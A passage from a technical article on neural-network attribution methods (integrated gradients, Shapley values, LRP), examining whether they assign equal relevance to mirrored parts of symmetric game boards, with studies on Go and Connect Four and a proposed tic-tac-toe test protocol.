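For example, the function x1x2 has slope x2 with respect to x1 and slope x1 with respect to x2. Suppose the path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) is the curve (t, t²), where t runs from 0 to 1. The relevance of x1 is the integral of t², which is 1/3, and the relevance of x2 is the integral of t × 2t, which is 2/3. On the straight path (t, t), both are 1/2.

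Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found a gap in the claim. The axiom only restricts the path when the two variables start equal and end equal. A method can follow the straight path in those cases and a curved one in all others, and it will still preserve symmetry. They construct one by adding a bend that disappears when the variables match at both ends. From (0, 0) to (1, ½), their path passes through about (0.44, 0.19), while the straight line passes through (0.44, 0.22). (They say that their paths never turn back, but from (0, 0) to (1, 3) the first variable initially drops below zero. A smaller bend would avoid this.)

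Lundstrom and Razaviyayn correct the claim by adding a second axiom, affine scale invariance. It requires the scores to stay the same when a variable's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Every path must then be a stretched copy of the path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1), and symmetry requires that path to be straight. Among methods that use paths on which no variable turns back, integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies both axioms.

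An invariant network gives mirrored squares of a self-mirrored board equal relevance if every point on the path is its own mirror image, whether or not the path is straight. Because the network is invariant, mirrored squares have equal gradients at each of these points, and they also change at the same rate along the path. The straight path from the empty board meets this condition.

**A kink along the whole path.** For the function min(x1, x2) from the introduction, the credit each variable gets can depend entirely on the path. This time, let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). If the path raises x1 first, the minimum stays at 0 until x2 starts to rise, so x2 gets all the credit. If it raises x2 first, x1 gets all the credit. Each variable's Shapley value is again 1/2.

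The straight path runs along the line x1 = x2, where the function has a kink and the partial derivatives don't exist. Lerma and Lucas point out the same problem for max(x1, x2). Suppose a network computes the minimum as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), and the software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, as is common. The gradient is then (1, 0) at every point on the path, so integrated gradients assigns all the relevance to x1, even though the function, the input and the baseline are all symmetric.

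This can easily happen with self-mirrored inputs, because any bias-free ReLU neuron that subtracts the right half of the input from the left half receives exactly zero on all of them. One remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation whose slope at zero is 1/2, when computing the map. The scores in the example then become (1/2, 1/2). A network with the mirrored pair ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) doesn't need the remedy, because the errors of the two neurons cancel.

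### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Apart from such kinks, Shapley values and integrated gradients depend only on the function the network computes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also depends on the weights, because at each layer it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives a general form of the rule. Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ its weight to neuron j in the next layer, so that i contributes aᵢwᵢⱼ to j. The relevance of i is

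Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α[aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺/pⱼ − β[aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁻/nⱼ) Rⱼ.

Here [z]⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and [z]⁻ is the size of z if z is negative and 0 otherwise. The terms pⱼ and nⱼ are the totals of the positive and negative contributions to j, including its bias. In practice, a small constant added to each total prevents division by zero. Users choose α and β with α − β = 1, which is meant to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count.

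A symmetric function is not enough to guarantee equal scores under this rule. Consider the network

f(x) = ReLU(2x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1).

When neither input is negative, f(x) = x1 + x2. At (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1), so gradient times input also gives (1, 1). The rule that counts only positive contributions works as follows:

1. The hidden neurons have activations 3 and 1, and the output is 3 − 1 = 2.
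2. Only the first neuron contributes positively to the output, so it gets all the relevance, 2.
3. That neuron receives 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so x1 gets 4/3 and x2 gets 2/3.

The second neuron cancels the extra weight on x1, but the rule ignores it because its contribution is negative. With α = 2 and β = 1, the formula gives (4/3, 8/3), so even the direction of the gap depends on the user's settings. (These scores add up to 4 instead of 2, because the hidden neurons have no negative contributions for β to balance.)

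The function above is not symmetric for negative inputs, but this doesn't cause the gap between the relevance scores. Subtracting ReLU(−2x1 − x2) and adding ReLU(−x1) makes the output x1 + x2 for all inputs. Both new neurons output 0 at (1, 1), so the scores stay at 4/3 and 2/3.

Some versions of LRP are safer. Dividing each neuron's relevance in proportion to all contributions, positive and negative, gives (1, 1) in this example. Sarpong and Commey note that one such version, LRP-ε, matches gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases.

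If every layer is equivariant, any of these rules gives mirrored parts of a self-mirrored input equal relevance. Mirrored partners in each layer have equal activations on such an input. If they also have equal relevance in one layer, their matching weights give equal relevance to the partners in the layer below, and so on down to the input. For example, ⅓[ReLU(2x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 + 2x2)] also equals x1 + x2 when neither input is negative, but its neurons are partners because swapping the inputs swaps them. At (1, 1), each neuron gets relevance 1. Each input gets 2/3 from one neuron and 1/3 from the other, for a total of 1.

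If LRP assigns different relevance to mirrored parts of a symmetric board, that is evidence that the network has unpaired weights. Another method is needed to show whether the network's outputs are also asymmetric.

### Attribution studies on Go and Connect Four

Researchers have applied these methods to game-playing networks, but mostly to find out which pieces matter. Neither of the two studies below reports a test on mirrored positions.

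**Groups of stones in Go.** Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, studied KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top human players. They wanted to extract patterns that people could learn from. They explained the output log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's estimate of White's chance of winning.

On each board, they chose five white and five black stones, left all the others in place, and ran the network on all 1,024 boards that result from removing some of the ten. From these ratings they calculated interactions, meaning effects that appear only when a certain group of stones is present. For two stones, the interaction is

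v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither).

They also allowed for effects that appear when at least one stone of a group is present. To score a coalition T of stones, they add up the effects I(S) of every group S that contains it, giving the coalition a share that depends on its size:

φ(T) = Σ (|T|/|S|) I(S).

They marked and scored 50 coalitions with guidance from professional players. Some scores made sense to the players. For example, adding a stone that they considered a wasted move lowered a coalition's score. Other scores puzzled them. In one game, stones 6, 7 and 8 together scored 1.00, in White's favour, while stones 3, 6 and 7 scored −1.15.

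Mirroring the board would have been an easy way to check the puzzling cases. If a coalition scores 1.00 on one board and 0.2 on its mirror image, the network has not learned a general pattern that people could use. Zhou and colleagues prove a symmetry property for their scores, but it guarantees only that the formula treats interchangeable stones equally, not that KataGo treats mirrored stones as interchangeable.

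In a test on a self-mirrored Go board, the ten chosen stones would have to include the mirror partner of each chosen stone off the axis. Partners have the same colour, so with five stones of each colour, at least one of each would have to lie on the axis. The fitting procedure can also shift each board's rating by up to 0.38 to allow for noise, so small gaps in relevance between partners could come from the fit.

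**Hidden colours in Connect Four.** Removing pieces may leave a board unlike anything in training. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) addresses this by training a Connect Four network on boards with some of the colours hidden. The input always showed which squares were occupied, but not always which player's pieces were on them. The Shapley value of a piece then measures the effect of revealing its colour.

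They estimated these values by sampling random orders, and calculated that about 26,500 samples keep the error below 0.01 with 99 percent confidence. This holds if the effect of a piece varies over a range of length 1. A change in probability can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the worst case requires four times as many samples.

The main experiment was a tournament in which every pair of attribution methods played 1,000 games. Each method chose which half of the colours to reveal to the network, which then picked a move. DeepShap, Guided Backpropagation and a search for the smallest sufficient set of pieces did best. Gradients and LRP were weaker, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came last.

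A second test measured how well the methods found the three pieces that a winning move completes into a line of four. Shapley sampling found at least two of them on at least 75 percent of boards, but DeepShap, gradients, LRP and Guided Backpropagation did much better. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that Shapley sampling did worse because the network's outputs were unreliable. A network trained on all levels of hiding gave essentially random outputs in many positions with more than half the colours hidden.

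Such outputs could also make relevance unequal, because random outputs for mirror-image boards need not match. The tournament wouldn't detect this, since a method can pick useful pieces and still favour one side.

The explained output was the probability of the chosen move, which would matter in a mirror test. On a self-mirrored board, only the probability of a move in the middle column should stay the same under the flip. For a move in column 3, the relevance of a piece on the left should instead equal that of its mirror partner for a move in column 5.

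The second is the cutoff at half the pieces. If two mirrored pieces tie for the last place, the method reveals one and hides the other, so a symmetric map leads to an asymmetric board.

### A protocol for tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to test without sampling. It has 100 unfinished positions that equal their own left-right mirror image, and 87 of them have marks outside the middle column. Calculating exact Shapley values for one position takes at most 256 runs of the network.

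1. List the 87 positions.
2. Train 20 networks from different random starts to predict the result for X under best play.
3. For each network f, build the averaged version ½(f(x) + f(Px)).
4. Explain the rating for X, taken before any final squashing function. Use gradients, integrated gradients from the empty board, Shapley values, and LRP with only positive contributions.
5. Measure the gap for every network and method, and do the same for the averaged versions.
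6. Retrain the networks with a deliberate asymmetry, and check that the test detects it.

A convenient measure of the gap is

G = Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / Σ(|Rᵢ| + |Rⱼ|),

where the sums run over the mirrored pairs of squares. G is 0 if all partners have equal scores and 1 if one partner in each pair gets everything. For the scores 4/3 and 2/3, it is 1/3. If all the scores are close to zero, G is meaningless, and the tester should leave the position out.

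The averaged networks can't treat left and right differently, so any gap in step 5 comes from rounding, kinks or the attribution method. This also holds for LRP, because the two runs of f act as mirrored halves of one larger network. The gap in step 5 is therefore the noise floor, and a gap in the original network is worth interpreting only if it is clearly larger.

The number of steps in integrated gradients doesn't affect this floor. Every point on the path is its own mirror image, so for an invariant network, too few steps make the scores equally inaccurate on both sides. For an asymmetric network, too few steps can distort the gap, so the total is still worth checking. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value.

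A test that finds no gap may be insensitive. One way to check is to train 20 new networks as a control, adding 0.2 to the training label whenever X holds the top left corner. If they learn the bonus, the Shapley value of a cross in that corner should exceed its partner's by about 0.2 more than before. A method that doesn't detect this difference can't rule out a similar one in the original networks.

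Untrained networks are a useful second control. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that relevance maps can look similar before and after researchers randomise a network's weights. If untrained networks have equally small relevance gaps between mirrored parts, training is not the reason the gaps are small.

A network can have a large gap between the relevance of the left and right parts even when the training data has no fault. If the data and the training procedure treat left and right alike, a network and its mirror image are equally likely results, so about half of the networks should favour each side. In that case, 15 or more of 20 networks would favour the same side only about 4 percent of the time. A consistent lean therefore suggests an error in the pipeline, such as a program that always lists the top left move first when it generates training games.

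**Reading the gaps.** The pattern across methods helps to locate the asymmetry:

| Which gaps exceed the floor? | Most likely reason |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, with or without the others | the network rates some mirror-image boards differently |
| Gradients or integrated gradients, but not Shapley values | asymmetry at fractional values that never occur on a real board, or a kink |
| LRP only | unpaired weights that compute a symmetric function |

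The first row holds for any number of marks, because the Shapley gap between two partners depends only on differences between the ratings of mirror-image boards. When the input has more marks, some of those boards are impossible positions, such as three crosses and no noughts. The network never trained on such positions, so its ratings of them may be arbitrary. A tester can repeat the experiment with networks trained on partly hidden boards, as in the Connect Four study, to check whether the gap remains.

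For larger games, exact Shapley values take too long to compute. Sampling random orders adds noise, but the tester can remove its effect on the comparison by also using the mirror image of every sampled order. For an invariant network, the scores of mirrored pieces then match exactly, however few orders the tester samples. Unlike averaging the maps, this doesn't hide a real asymmetry, because the network still evaluates each board and its mirror image separately.
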